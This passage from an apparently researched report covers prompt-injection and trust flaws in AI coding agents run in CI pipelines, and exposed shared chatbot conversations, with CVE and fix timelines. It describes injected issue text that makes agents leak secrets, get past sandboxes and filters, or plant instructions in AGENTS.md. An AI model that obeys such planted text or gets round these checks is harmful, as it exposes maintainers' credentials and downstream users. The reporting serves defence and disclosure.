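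Google fixed both flaws in Gemini CLI version 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of run-gemini-cli, the GitHub action that runs the agent. Gemini CLI now loads a project's settings only if the maintainers have explicitly marked the folder as trusted, and it applies the tool list in yolo mode.

These changes broke existing workflows. Jobs that had relied on automatic trust stopped loading their project settings until someone updated the jobs, and Google warned that jobs affected by the stricter tool list "may fail silently." The companion action normally installs the newest Gemini CLI, so many projects would have received both the protection and the disruption automatically. Projects pinned to an older version stayed vulnerable until they upgraded.

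The disruption was probably worth it, since maintainers could hardly guard against a default they didn't know about. But the new rule still depends on them. Google tells maintainers whose workflows handle strangers' submissions to follow its security guidance before declaring the folder trusted. Anyone who skips the guidance and declares the folder trusted just to get a broken job running restores the old behavior.

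### Which flaw CVE-2026-12537 covers

The advisory had no CVE number when The Hacker News covered it in April. Google published one, CVE-2026-12537, on June 24. News and research accounts disagree about which flaw the 10.0 score applies to. One SecurityWeek article says it applies to the ignored tool list, as does Lisichkin, who found that flaw for Pillar Security. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) links the score to a failure to keep secrets away from programs that the agent starts.

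The CVE Program's official entry, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), covers the folder-trust flaw, in which an attacker uses a settings file in the project to run code before the sandbox starts. The entry doesn't mention the tool list. It credits Elad Meged of Novee and Devansh Batham, not Lisichkin.

According to the entry, when Gemini CLI started its sandbox, it used a value from the project's settings file in a system command without first making the value safe. This programming error, called command injection, is much older than AI agents.

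The ignored tool list seems to have no CVE number of its own. Google's advisory gave one score to both flaws, so two teams could each report a "CVSS 10" finding. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists the folder-trust flaw at 10.0 under CVSS version 4 but 7.8 under version 3, whereas Google's advisory gave 10.0 under version 3. CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on June 24.

### From a public issue to Google's own code

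Lisichkin first found the tool-list problem in an agent that labelled issues for Draco, another Google project. When he tested it on the live repository, the agent published the workflow's Gemini key and other credentials in a public issue. Pillar blanked the issue and reported the leak on April 16, and Google deleted the exposed issues the same day. Lisichkin then found the same workflow in Gemini CLI's repository and at least eight other Google repositories.

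In the Gemini CLI workflow, engineers deliberately withheld the job's GitHub access token from the agent and left a comment explaining that the job ran on untrusted input. But an earlier step in the same job had saved a copy of the token on the runner's disk, where the agent could read it.

That token couldn't change the code, but it could start other workflows, one of which had a token that could. An attacker could have used the second token to add code to Gemini CLI, and Google would have shipped it to everyone who installed the next version.

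Pillar tested the full chain on copies of the workflows in its own GitHub organization, and it loosened Google's instructions to the model. The test therefore shows how far an attacker could get after a successful prompt injection, but not how often an injection would succeed against Google's real instructions. The leak from Draco proves that at least one did.

Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on April 17 and released the fixed version a week later. By June, Lisichkin had found that the tool list still wasn't working in Google's own workflows.

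The cause was a renamed setting. Newer versions of Gemini CLI looked for the list of permitted tools under a new name and ignored the old one, which Google's workflows still used. In yolo mode, Gemini CLI allowed every tool when it found no list. The workflow file appeared to limit the agent to two tools, but the limit had no effect. The April fix worked only for projects that used the new name.

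Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, says he discovered partly by accident that the agent could run a program that should have been off limits. He had been trying to get the model to reveal a cloud credential with the two tools he thought it had, but it stopped repeating the token accurately after about 900 of its more than 3,000 characters. Then his testing software got the agent to run the program, and the attack no longer depended on the model repeating a long string correctly.

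The credential gave broad access because a setup script that Google supplied with the action had allowed the workflow's cloud account to act as any other account in the same Google Cloud project, including one with broad editing rights. Google said this project was a sandbox used only for handling Gemini CLI issues. But Google offered the same script to customers, whose projects might contain much more.

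Lisichkin reported this on June 11, and the first fixes appeared on June 17. Google tightened the tool limits, hid the credential file from the agent and restricted what the account could do.

### How any bot could start Claude's agent

Anthropic offers a similar action, Claude Code GitHub Actions, which by default can change a project's code, issues and workflow files, so only people with permission to change the project were supposed to be able to start it. In January 2026 RyotaK, a security researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the permission check also allowed any bot to start it.

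A bot in this sense is a GitHub App, a program with its own GitHub account. Anthropic's check recognized bots by their names and accepted all of them, apparently on the assumption that a project's maintainers had installed them. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in any public project, even one where nobody has installed it. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human.

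*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes using this mistake to get a stranger's text to the model, then using prompt injection to make the model reveal the workflow's secrets. An attacker could use those secrets to obtain a token that allowed changes to the project. The repository for Anthropic's action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action there, and the change would have spread to the projects that use it.

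RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it by January 16. The next day he reported a second group of problems, which took much longer to fix.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any GitHub user start the agent, and many projects copied it. The documentation described this option as risky, but an agent that sorts public bug reports has to read text from anyone. The GitHub action also published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, so an attacker could trick the agent into leaking secrets there. An attacker with limited access could also edit a trusted person's issue after it had started the agent but before the agent read it.

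Anthropic switched off the public summary by default and made the action ignore text edited after the job began. It also removed secrets from the programs that Claude Code starts. Anthropic fixed only the check on bots within four days, and RyotaK's timeline lists several rounds of fixes and new bypasses from February to April. He says version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes.

Attackers were exploiting the same weakness by then. In February they put a prompt injection in the title of an issue for Cline, another coding agent, whose maintainers used Claude to sort issues. They stole a key for publishing software and released an unauthorized version of Cline, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

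RyotaK still advises projects not to let strangers start the agent, even if it has few permissions. By June he had reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

### One method against three companies' agents

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, had reported a related problem to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same method on Google's and GitHub's agents. Guan published the results in April 2026 as "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the term for the channel through which attackers direct hacked machines. In these attacks the channel was GitHub, where the attacker wrote instructions and the agent put the stolen keys.

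Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, placed the title of each pull request directly in the model's instructions. It also let the model use all its tools and passed the workflow's secrets to the program. Guan got it to publish credentials as though they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent required a maintainer to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. The maintainer couldn't see the instructions on the page because Guan had put them in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

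GitHub's agent, Copilot, was also the best protected of the three. GitHub filtered secrets out of the environment in which Copilot ran commands, scanned its changes for anything resembling a key, and limited its network access. Guan got past all three protections, according to his post as reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The filter removed secrets from the commands' environment but not from other programs on the same machine. The network limits had to allow connections to GitHub because Copilot submits its changes there.

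None of the three companies removed the underlying weakness. Anthropic blocked one program that Guan had used and said it hadn't designed the action to withstand prompt injection. Google added warnings to the model's instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. Guan said the method still worked in principle against Anthropic's action, though he hadn't tried a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

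The attack on Claude's reviewer arrived through a pull request, so GitHub's default of withholding secrets from forks would stop it in many public projects. That default doesn't help against the attacks on Gemini and Copilot, which came through issues.

### A file reader outside the sandbox

On June 5, 2026, Microsoft described another way to get keys out of Anthropic's action. Its researchers had started looking after seeing people try prompt injection on AI workflows in public repositories.

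By then, Anthropic had made it harder for commands to reach secrets. When a project let strangers start the agent, Claude Code automatically removed secrets from the environment where commands ran, and it could also run those commands in a sandbox. But its separate file-reading tool ran inside the main program, where the secrets remained, so a deceived model could still use that tool to get them.

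Microsoft tested this with Anthropic's protection switched on, so a careless configuration doesn't explain the result. Microsoft's prompt injection also got past two other obstacles. The model would probably have refused to print something it recognized as a key, and GitHub hides known kinds of keys in its logs and comments.

They reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks the file reader from certain sensitive system files. The fix closes this route, but the reader still appears to run outside the sandbox, based on Microsoft's description. The flaw that emerged on Macs in November had a similar cause.

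### Novee's attacks on the developers' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee covered several of these problems in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on August 5, 2026. He had tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories, with the default configurations. An attacker needed only an ordinary GitHub account and one malicious issue. The companies had set up the workflows themselves, so a customer's mistake could not explain the problems.

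Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's action, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. Claude Code ran 23 checks for dangerous commands, but they treated one Git option as harmless text when Git would treat it as the name of a program to run, which let Meged run his own code. Anthropic then removed the agent's command-line access, but he got secrets out with reading commands that Claude Code approved automatically. The third flaw was in a list of websites that the agent could visit without asking.

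Only this last flaw seems to have received a CVE number, CVE-2026-54316. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anyone can publish pages there, so an attacker could do so and use the agent's visits to them to send data out. A project's own restrictions on the agent's tools didn't stop these visits. Snyk's *Covert Storage Channel Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2026) credits Novee with finding the flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163.

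The flaw's severity score is 6.0 ("medium"), which is reasonable for a leak that depends on prompt injection. But the first of the three flaws was more serious, because it let an attacker run code. A company that knew only this CVE entry would badly underestimate Meged's work.

Accounts of the Gemini CLI part of the talk are harder to reconcile. Witts describes a program that could read its parent process's secrets. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, mentions that flaw and a way to bypass limits on commands. Both also cite Google's score of 10.0 and its new trust rules, which belong to the April advisory. Meged may have combined several weaknesses in one demonstration. The official CVE entry is a better guide to what Google scored.

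At OpenAI, a workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, with more authority on the second run. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into AGENTS.md, which Codex reads for project guidance. The second run then followed them as if the project's maintainers had written them. Underhill identifies the main risk here as prompt injection that persists from one stage to the next, whereas the main risks for Anthropic and Google include stolen credentials.

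OpenAI divided its workflow into isolated jobs and now describes AGENTS.md as untrusted input. These changes protect OpenAI's own repository, but Underhill warns that other projects that run Codex in several stages may still have the problem, because they would have to separate the stages themselves.

Meged attributes all three cases to a product marking something as safe at one stage and a more powerful part of the product later relying on that mark. This explanation fits Codex very well. It also fits the approved website, because trusting a site enough to read from it is different from trusting it with a project's secrets.

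### Which attacks had to deceive the model

Every case included an error in software or configuration, but only one attack worked without prompt injection.

| Case | The error | Did the attacker have to deceive the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, folder trust | It loaded settings from a stranger's code | No |
| Gemini CLI, tool list (April and June) | It ignored the limits that maintainers had set | Yes |
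| Claude Code action, bots | It treated every bot as trusted | Yes, once past the check |
| Comment and Control | Agents that read strangers' text could also reach secrets | Yes |
| Claude Code, file reader | One tool ran outside the protections for commands | Yes |
| Claude Code, approved website | It approved a site where anyone can publish | Yes |
| Codex, two runs | The second run trusted a file that the first could change | Yes, in the first run |

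A more cautious model would not have helped with the folder-trust flaw, because the attacker's code ran before the model could act. In the other cases, a model that never followed strangers' instructions would have stopped the attack, but no developer has such a model. The Next Web cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and attackers who adapted their approach succeeded more than 85% of the time.

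Models resist some attempts to manipulate them. Lisichkin reports that Gemini refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name. In February, an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw tried to mislead a Claude-based code reviewer, but Claude detected the attempt and refused, according to The Next Web.

But refusals give a pipeline limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who opens ten issues has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Lisichkin adds that an attacker can copy a public workflow and practise on the copy, so the maintainers might see only the attempt that works.

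Guan argues that prompt injection isn't really a bug in these agents, since they are meant to read titles and comments from strangers. That explains why they read untrusted text, but not why a security reviewer could run any command or why a job that labels issues held a token that could start other workflows. Anthropic and Google chose those permissions, and could have chosen differently without a better model.

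Some exposure would remain even then. RyotaK points out that Anthropic's action needs a key to Anthropic's service to run, so even an agent with almost no permissions holds a key worth stealing.

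## What harm is documented, and what could not be undone?

Strangers read and copied shared chats, although reporters learned little about what happened afterward to the people in them. Attackers used coding agents in at least two thefts, but few of the flaws researchers reported have a known link to an attack.

### What strangers could read

Reporters found similar material in the exposed ChatGPT, Grok and Claude chats. Some people had written about their health, relationships and legal questions, and others had pasted in work documents or résumés. In the ChatGPT chats, 404 Media saw what appeared to be nondisclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, 2026) mentions meeting notes, and TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* describes what looked like transcripts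 of private exchanges.

Material like this often concerns people other than the user, such as the other party to a contract, another speaker in a transcript, or the user's colleagues, patients and relatives. The argument that users chose to share their chats doesn't apply to these people, who never pressed a share button.

Nolan reported that the Grok conversations included at least one password. In July 2026, Nolan and Cox both wrote that Claude chats "reportedly" included cryptocurrency wallet keys, without confirming it. Schneier on Security repeats the claim in Cox's words, so it is not independent confirmation. If the keys were real, their owners had little time to move their funds, because anyone with a wallet's private key can spend what is in it, and nobody can reverse the payment.

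A few of the Grok chats were a danger to other people. Nolan saw one in which Grok explained how to make an illegal drug and another in which it gave detailed instructions for an assassination, both against xAI's rules. Anyone could now find these answers through a search engine.

These examples don't show how common such material was, because reporters pick out the most striking chats. Digital Digging described most of the archived conversations it found as harmless.

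### How often shared chats contain private details

The best estimate comes from Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*. In August 2025 they gathered the addresses of nearly 124,000 shared chats from search engines and web archives, and downloaded 102,627 of the chats. They analyzed 100,342 of these: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google's Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot.

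The researchers analyzed only what users had written, because chatbots' replies can contain invented personal data. Their software first replaced recognizable items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with coded placeholders. A language model on the researchers' own machine then searched each conversation for 44 types of private information and rated the risk of what it found. A user's actual Social Security number would count as a critical risk, but a question about the format of such numbers would not.

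The model detected private information in 8,131 conversations (8.1%). It rated about three quarters of the 9,623 instances as low risk, 1,984 as high and 247 as critical. The critical instances included working credentials, health records that pointed to an identifiable person, and details about children.

| Kind of information | Finds |
|---|---|
| Location, mostly addresses | 3,485 |
| Names, jobs, family and other personal details | 2,217 |
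| Official or account identifiers | 1,030 |
| Contact details | 829 |
| Financial details | 447 |
| Health | 327 |
| Passwords, keys and other credentials | 250 |

Location may not belong at the top. Three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations to check the model, and its results matched their majority view 77.5% of the time. The model reported location details in 24 chats, while the experts counted about 12 on average, partly because it flagged chats that merely named a city. It also missed many jobs and employers, finding personal details of that general kind in 40 chats, against an average of 68 for the experts.

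The true share of chats containing private information could be higher or lower than 8.1%. In the same check, the model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 chats that the experts considered free of private information and missed 31 of the 100 that did contain it. At the first rate, it would have flagged about 14,000 chats in the full collection even if none contained anything private, yet it flagged only 8,131. The sample must have been harder to judge than the full collection, so we can't use its error rates to correct the total.

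Mollaeefar and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound for what people tell chatbots, since users presumably don't share their most sensitive conversations. That is reasonable, but it concerns chats nobody shared. A better reason to think the study undercounts is that it didn't treat religion, race, political opinion or sexual orientation as separate categories, because software can't judge them reliably. It might not have counted a chat in which someone asks which political party to join, like those WIRED saw on Bing.

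In the study, about 7% of the ChatGPT conversations contained private information, compared with 10% of the Gemini ones and 37% of the Copilot ones. These differences are not a reliable measure of how careless each product's users are, because the Copilot sample is small and the researchers could study only links that a search engine or archive had picked up.

Long conversations were riskier. Among the 2,036 longest, 20% contained private information, and 60% of the instances found in those chats came in the last quarter of the conversation. People may grow more trusting as they go on, or, as the researchers acknowledge, they may just reach the point where the chatbot needs specifics. A longer text also has more room for private details. A shared link normally shows the conversation from the start, and a user who wants to show a friend the final answer can easily forget what else is there.

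The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive. People talked about their emotions in about 10% of them, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*. OpenAI had put the share below 3%. Gizmodo suggests that the methods may have differed or that people who share chats may not be typical. The Post also counted conversations while OpenAI counted messages, so one emotional message could be enough for the Post to count a long conversation as emotional. An emotional chat with no name or address in it may be embarrassing without identifying anyone.

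SafetyDetectives, a website that reviews security products, analyzed a much smaller set of 1,000 conversations in *ChatGPT Leaks* (Sanganeria, 2025). Breaker Rolfe (2025), in *Users Share Personal, Emotional, Confidential Info with ChatGPT*, summarizes the results as a mixture of identifying details, emotional disclosures and confidential material. This matches what reporters saw, though the sample is too small to show much about rare but serious cases such as exposed passwords.

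### Why removal from search didn't end the exposure

Suppose a woman shares a chat about a dispute with her employer, and a friend posts the link on a forum. Google lists the address, the Internet Archive saves the page and a researcher downloads it. She now has to ask Google to remove the listing, the Internet Archive to remove the saved page and the researcher to delete the download.

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
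|---|---|---|---|
| Unsharing the chat | The user or the chatbot's developer | Anyone opening the original link | Copies elsewhere and, for a while, the search listing |
| Delisting the address | Each search engine, sometimes at the developer's request | People finding the chat through that engine | The live page, other search engines and all copies |
| Removing an archived copy | The archive | People reading the chat there | Copies that people have already downloaded |

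In their quick cleanups, the developers mostly removed chats from search results. After the Claude chats disappeared from Google in July 2026, anyone with the address could still open many of them, and some remained on other search engines. By then people had saved and circulated many of the conversations, according to TechSpot.

A developer can go further and disable the links. Mollaeefar and colleagues report that the links they collected no longer open, because the companies changed how sharing works or removed old shared content. Disabling links protects users who missed the news, but it also breaks links people shared on purpose.

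Disabling a shared link doesn't remove copies saved in the Internet Archive. In August 2025, 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 conversations there. Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible* (2025) gives a higher number for what is probably the same discovery. Digital Digging had counted 110,000 from ChatGPT alone. These counts must overlap heavily, so adding them would count many chats more than once.

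Mark Graham, who directs the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that the archive would probably honor a request from OpenAI to exclude its shared chat links from the public collection, but that OpenAI hadn't made one. Digital Digging said it had notified OpenAI and received no answer. Graham commented in the first days of the cleanup, and OpenAI may have asked later. Any delay mattered because an exclusion doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

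Researchers made many such copies. The public *ShareChat* data set alone contains 142,808 conversations. A later study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), used a version downloaded on August 1, 2026, which still held 129,584 conversations, including 94,086 from ChatGPT and 13,149 from Grok. That version is smaller because it includes fewer languages, not because people had withdrawn their chats.

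Research on these conversations is valuable, and the private-data study depended on them. But a user who turns off a link has no practical way to find out who has the text or to take it back. Mollaeefar and colleagues were more cautious than most, keeping their collection within the team, promising to delete it after publication and releasing only totals. They could do this because they wanted to measure a problem, whereas a public data set is useful only if other people can download it.

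### Whether attackers have used the flaws in coding agents

In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added seven flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The affected products included LiteLLM, which passes requests from a company's programs to AI models, and Starlette, a toolkit for building web services. The article also names Kestra, which automates workflows, and the network security company SonicWall. Attackers are exploiting software that AI services depend on, but none of these four is a coding agent.

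CISA also assesses some flaws individually when they become public. It recorded no exploitation in its assessments of the command-check flaw in Claude Code and the folder-trust flaw in Gemini CLI, but each assessment describes the situation on a particular day and wouldn't include later attacks.

CISA's catalogue also excludes flaws that have no CVE number. Plugin4Shell, the flaw that let an attacker swap an approved add-on, still had no number ten days after Air Security disclosed it, so CISA could not have listed it then even if an attack through it had been confirmed.

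Victims might not notice an attack. The flaw that sent a user's Anthropic key to another server did so without running any of the attacker's code, and Gemini CLI's early logs apparently didn't record the commands it had run. The lack of reported attacks is therefore only weak evidence that there were none. In most cases the developers had released a fix before the details became public, so criminals who learned of a flaw from the news could attack only users who hadn't updated.

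Criminals also have simpler ways to reach the same machines. In August 2025, attackers altered Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, and published the altered versions on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a hidden script collected passwords, access tokens and wallet files and uploaded them to a public page in the developer's GitHub account, where other people could take them too.

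The script also looked for coding agents on the machine, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and told it to search for valuable files. The attackers used a coding agent in a real theft, but the theft did not depend on any of the flaws in how agents handle trust, commands or plugins. The attackers' code was already running with the user's permissions and could have searched the disk by itself, so even a perfect trust dialog in Claude Code would not have stopped the theft.

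The attackers got into Nx through a flaw more like those in build pipelines. One of the project's automated jobs inserted the title of a pull request, which any stranger could write, into a command. The attackers used this to obtain the key for publishing new versions. Claude Code's security reviewer later had a very similar weakness, but there an AI model, rather than the shell, treated the title as an instruction.

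The February 2026 attack on the coding agent Cline is the clearest case of criminals exploiting a weakness that researchers had found in these products. The attackers stole a publishing key through the Claude-based agent that sorted Cline's issues, then released a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it.

The attackers used the weakness RyotaK had reported to Anthropic in January, in which a workflow lets any GitHub user start the agent. The faulty check on bots, which Anthropic had already fixed, was not involved. Because Cline's maintainers had chosen to let strangers start the agent, the attack did not require an error in Claude Code itself, and it did not exploit any of Claude Code's numbered vulnerabilities. But it was the kind of attack researchers had warned about, and it reached other people's computers.

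The damage could have been much worse. The attackers installed OpenClaw, which is a legitimate program, though it has wide access to a computer. They could have used the same release to install a program that stole passwords. The attack that Lisichkin tested on copies of Google's workflows could have reached Gemini CLI's users in the same way.

Some other cases fall between a test and an attack. Before Pillar blanked the issue, a criminal could have copied the credentials that leaked in Lisichkin's Draco test. Microsoft saw prompt injection attempts in public projects but didn't report that any had succeeded. These cases show that outsiders are looking for such openings, but not how often they succeed.

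### Lawsuits and regulators

In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI misled users and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The case concerns this alleged review, not the exposure of shared chats in search engines.

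Nolan and TechSpot mention no lawsuit, official inquiry or breach notice over the Claude chats, but both wrote within days of the exposure, too early for most legal action. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints about companies, lists Cox's article as an allegation against Anthropic. The listing records public criticism and has no legal force.

European law gives users the most obvious grounds for a complaint. When the Grok chats appeared, Nolan pointed out that mishandling personal information may violate the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which includes a right to have data erased. If a company has made someone's data public and must erase it, the law also requires the company to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies. Those others could include search engines and archives, where copies remained after delisting from Google.

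This duty could apply to the company if it made the chats public. The company has a stronger defense if the user made them public by creating a link, although that defense is weaker if the user had no warning that search engines might list the page.

The GDPR normally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the law defines a breach as a failure of security, and TechSpot describes the chat exposures as the ordinary result of putting shared links on the open web. A company that took this view would see no reason to notify the regulator. Notification isn't an issue for most of the flaws in coding agents, since a flaw that nobody has exploited has not exposed anyone's data.

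### Comparing the two kinds of harm

The exposed chats have probably affected more people so far than the coding-agent flaws, but most of them only slightly. In the study of about 100,000 conversations, the model flagged roughly one critical disclosure per 400 chats. At that rate, the 370,000 Grok conversations that Forbes counted would include about 900 critical disclosures. The estimate is rough because Grok's users had no separate choice about whether their shared chats appeared in search engines, and because the model made many mistakes. It suggests that serious exposures were a small share of the total but too numerous to dismiss.

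By contrast, most flaws in coding agents may never have hurt anyone, but one successful attack on a popular tool can reach thousands of computers at once, and each may hold credentials for an employer's systems. The Cline attack is evidence that this danger is not purely theoretical. An average of the known damage would be misleading, because most of the risk lies in a rare event that could be far larger than anything seen so far.

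A developer whose access token is stolen through a flaw in a coding agent can cancel the token within minutes and install a corrected version of the agent. That stops the thief from taking more, but it doesn't bring back stolen money or source code. A person whose diagnosis, family conflict or home address appeared in a shared chat can turn off the link and ask search engines and archives to remove their copies, but they can't change the facts that strangers have already read.

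## How did the developers respond, and whose fault did they say it was?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually fixed a flaw in their coding agents within a few weeks of accepting that it was one. Their disagreements with researchers were mostly about which reports deserved a fix. When they rejected a report, they tended to say that the product had worked as designed and that the user had made the decisive choice. OpenAI held its ChatGPT checkbox to a stricter standard and withdrew it, although it too had worked as designed.

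### How long the fixes took

Check Point published dated timelines for the flaws it found in Codex and Claude Code. The trackr.live security blog post *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* gives dates for two of the pipeline flaws. The table also includes other cases with known dates and shows the number of days from the private report to the fix. Air Security has said only that it told the developers about Plugin4Shell in June, so the Plugin4Shell rows give upper or lower limits.

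| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action, trust in any bot | January 12, 2026 | January 16, 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Code, file reader outside the sandbox | April 29, 2026 | May 5, 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI, ignored tool list | April 16, 2026 | April 24, 2026 | 8 |
| Codex, settings folder chosen by the project | August 7, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Code, Plugin4Shell | June 2026 | June 16, 2026 | 15 at most |
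| Claude Code, MCP approval | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 |
| Gemini CLI, list of allowed commands | June 27, 2025 | July 25, 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Code, hooks | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 |
| Claude Code, API key | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 61 |
| Codex, Plugin4Shell | June 2026 | By August 12, 2026 | 72 at most |
| GitHub Copilot, Plugin4Shell | June 2026 | No sign of a fix by September 27, 2026 | At least 89 |
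| Gemini CLI, Plugin4Shell | June 2026 | Google declined | None |

Half of the eight cases with exact dates took 13 days or less. All eight fell within the 90 days that many researchers give a company before they publish.

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be unfair because the repairs differed in size. OpenAI only had to stop a project file from moving Codex's settings folder. Anthropic had to rewrite a dialog to fix the hooks flaw. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe a "collaborative refinement process" before the final version, so some of the 36 days went into getting the wording right.

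Anthropic's handling of the three Claude Code flaws that Check Point found also looks worse when the flaws are considered together. Eight days after Anthropic finished the new warning, Check Point reported a way around it. The first report and the last fix were 160 days apart, and Anthropic had at least one unresolved report from Check Point on 116 of those days.

The shortest time in the table, Anthropic's four days, is probably the most misleading. Anthropic fixed the check on bots in that time, but it was still working on related problems in April, after attackers had used one of them against Cline. Google's eight-day fix was also incomplete, and in June it still wasn't working in Google's own workflows.

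The count stops when the developer releases a fix, which may be well before anyone installs it. Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly people updated these agents. Fixes probably spread quickly to copies that update automatically and slowly to pipelines pinned to an old version.

A table of fixes also leaves out most of the reports that companies rejected. The maker of the coding agent Cursor closed one such report after eight days without changing anything. In such a table, a company that rejects the hardest reports will seem to fix flaws quickly.

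### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program allows certain organizations, called numbering authorities, to assign CVE numbers. The authority is often the company that makes the product. OpenAI (2025) published its rules for assigning numbers on November 20, 2025. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became an authority on July 28, 2026. Another authority must therefore have assigned the earlier numbers for Anthropic's products. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US agency that pays for the program, said AI companies "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

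If the maker isn't an authority, a researcher can apply to MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the program. MITRE can also assign a number after a valid dispute over a maker's refusal, so a maker can't veto one. Researchers who dispute a refusal wait in the same queue as other applicants. MITRE looks for reasonable evidence that the flaw exists and publishes an entry only once the essential details are public.

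A company that numbers its own flaws still has a lot of say over which ones get a CVE number. OpenAI assigns these numbers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. This exclusion is sensible, because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server. But it also means an exposure like the one involving ChatGPT's shared chats would normally get no CVE number, even if OpenAI had considered it a security flaw.

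OpenAI also doesn't assign numbers to misconfigurations. This exclusion is harder to apply fairly, since the company and the researcher often disagree about whether a problem is a misconfiguration. If OpenAI decides that a customer set up Codex badly, it puts the fault on the customer and also leaves the problem out of the catalogue, where other customers could have seen it.

The main cases came out as follows.

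| What the developer or MITRE published | Flaws |
|---|---|
| An entry with a CVE number | Claude Code's MCP approval, API key, command check and approved website; Codex's settings folder; Gemini CLI's folder trust |
| An advisory, but apparently no separate CVE number | Claude Code's hooks; Gemini CLI's ignored tool list |
| Neither | Claude Code's file reader; its action's trust in bots; the "Comment and Control" attacks; Codex's two runs in one folder; Plugin4Shell, as of September 27, 2026 |

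Most of the cases with neither come from pipelines. trackr.live attributes this to companies treating prompt injection as model behavior rather than a software defect. It argues that a leak of working keys deserves the same public notice whatever its cause.

That is a good argument about how companies should behave, but it doesn't fully explain what they did. The flaw in the check on bots was an ordinary programming error. According to trackr.live, Anthropic scored it 7.8 in its own reward program and paid RyotaK $4,800, yet it got no CVE. The approved-website flaw depended on prompt injection and did get one. I can find no rule that fits both decisions, and inconsistency seems the more likely explanation.

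### What a missing number costs

A company that checks its developers' software against the CVE catalogue can flag an old copy of Claude Code because of CVE-2025-59536. The flaw in the file reader has no CVE entry, so a copy with fixes for every catalogued flaw but not for that one would pass. According to trackr.live, Guan makes the same point about the flaws he reported. People who stay on old versions may never learn that they are exposed.

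An advisory without a CVE number still helps somewhat. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists the hooks flaw with a score of 8.7 and no CVE, so readers of the bulletin could act on it. Some scanners also use advisories directly.

The official record of a flaw can also be published late. MITRE reserved CVE-2025-61260 for the Codex flaw on September 26, 2025, according to GCVE's copy of the record (2026). Mill and Vanunu published their findings on December 1, but the official record did not appear until April 14, 2026, 134 days later. Mend, a company that sells security tools, had listed the flaw in its vulnerability database (2025) on November 30, while GitLab's entry is dated April 14. In the meantime, whether a company got a warning could depend on which database its scanner used.

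### Why one flaw has two scores

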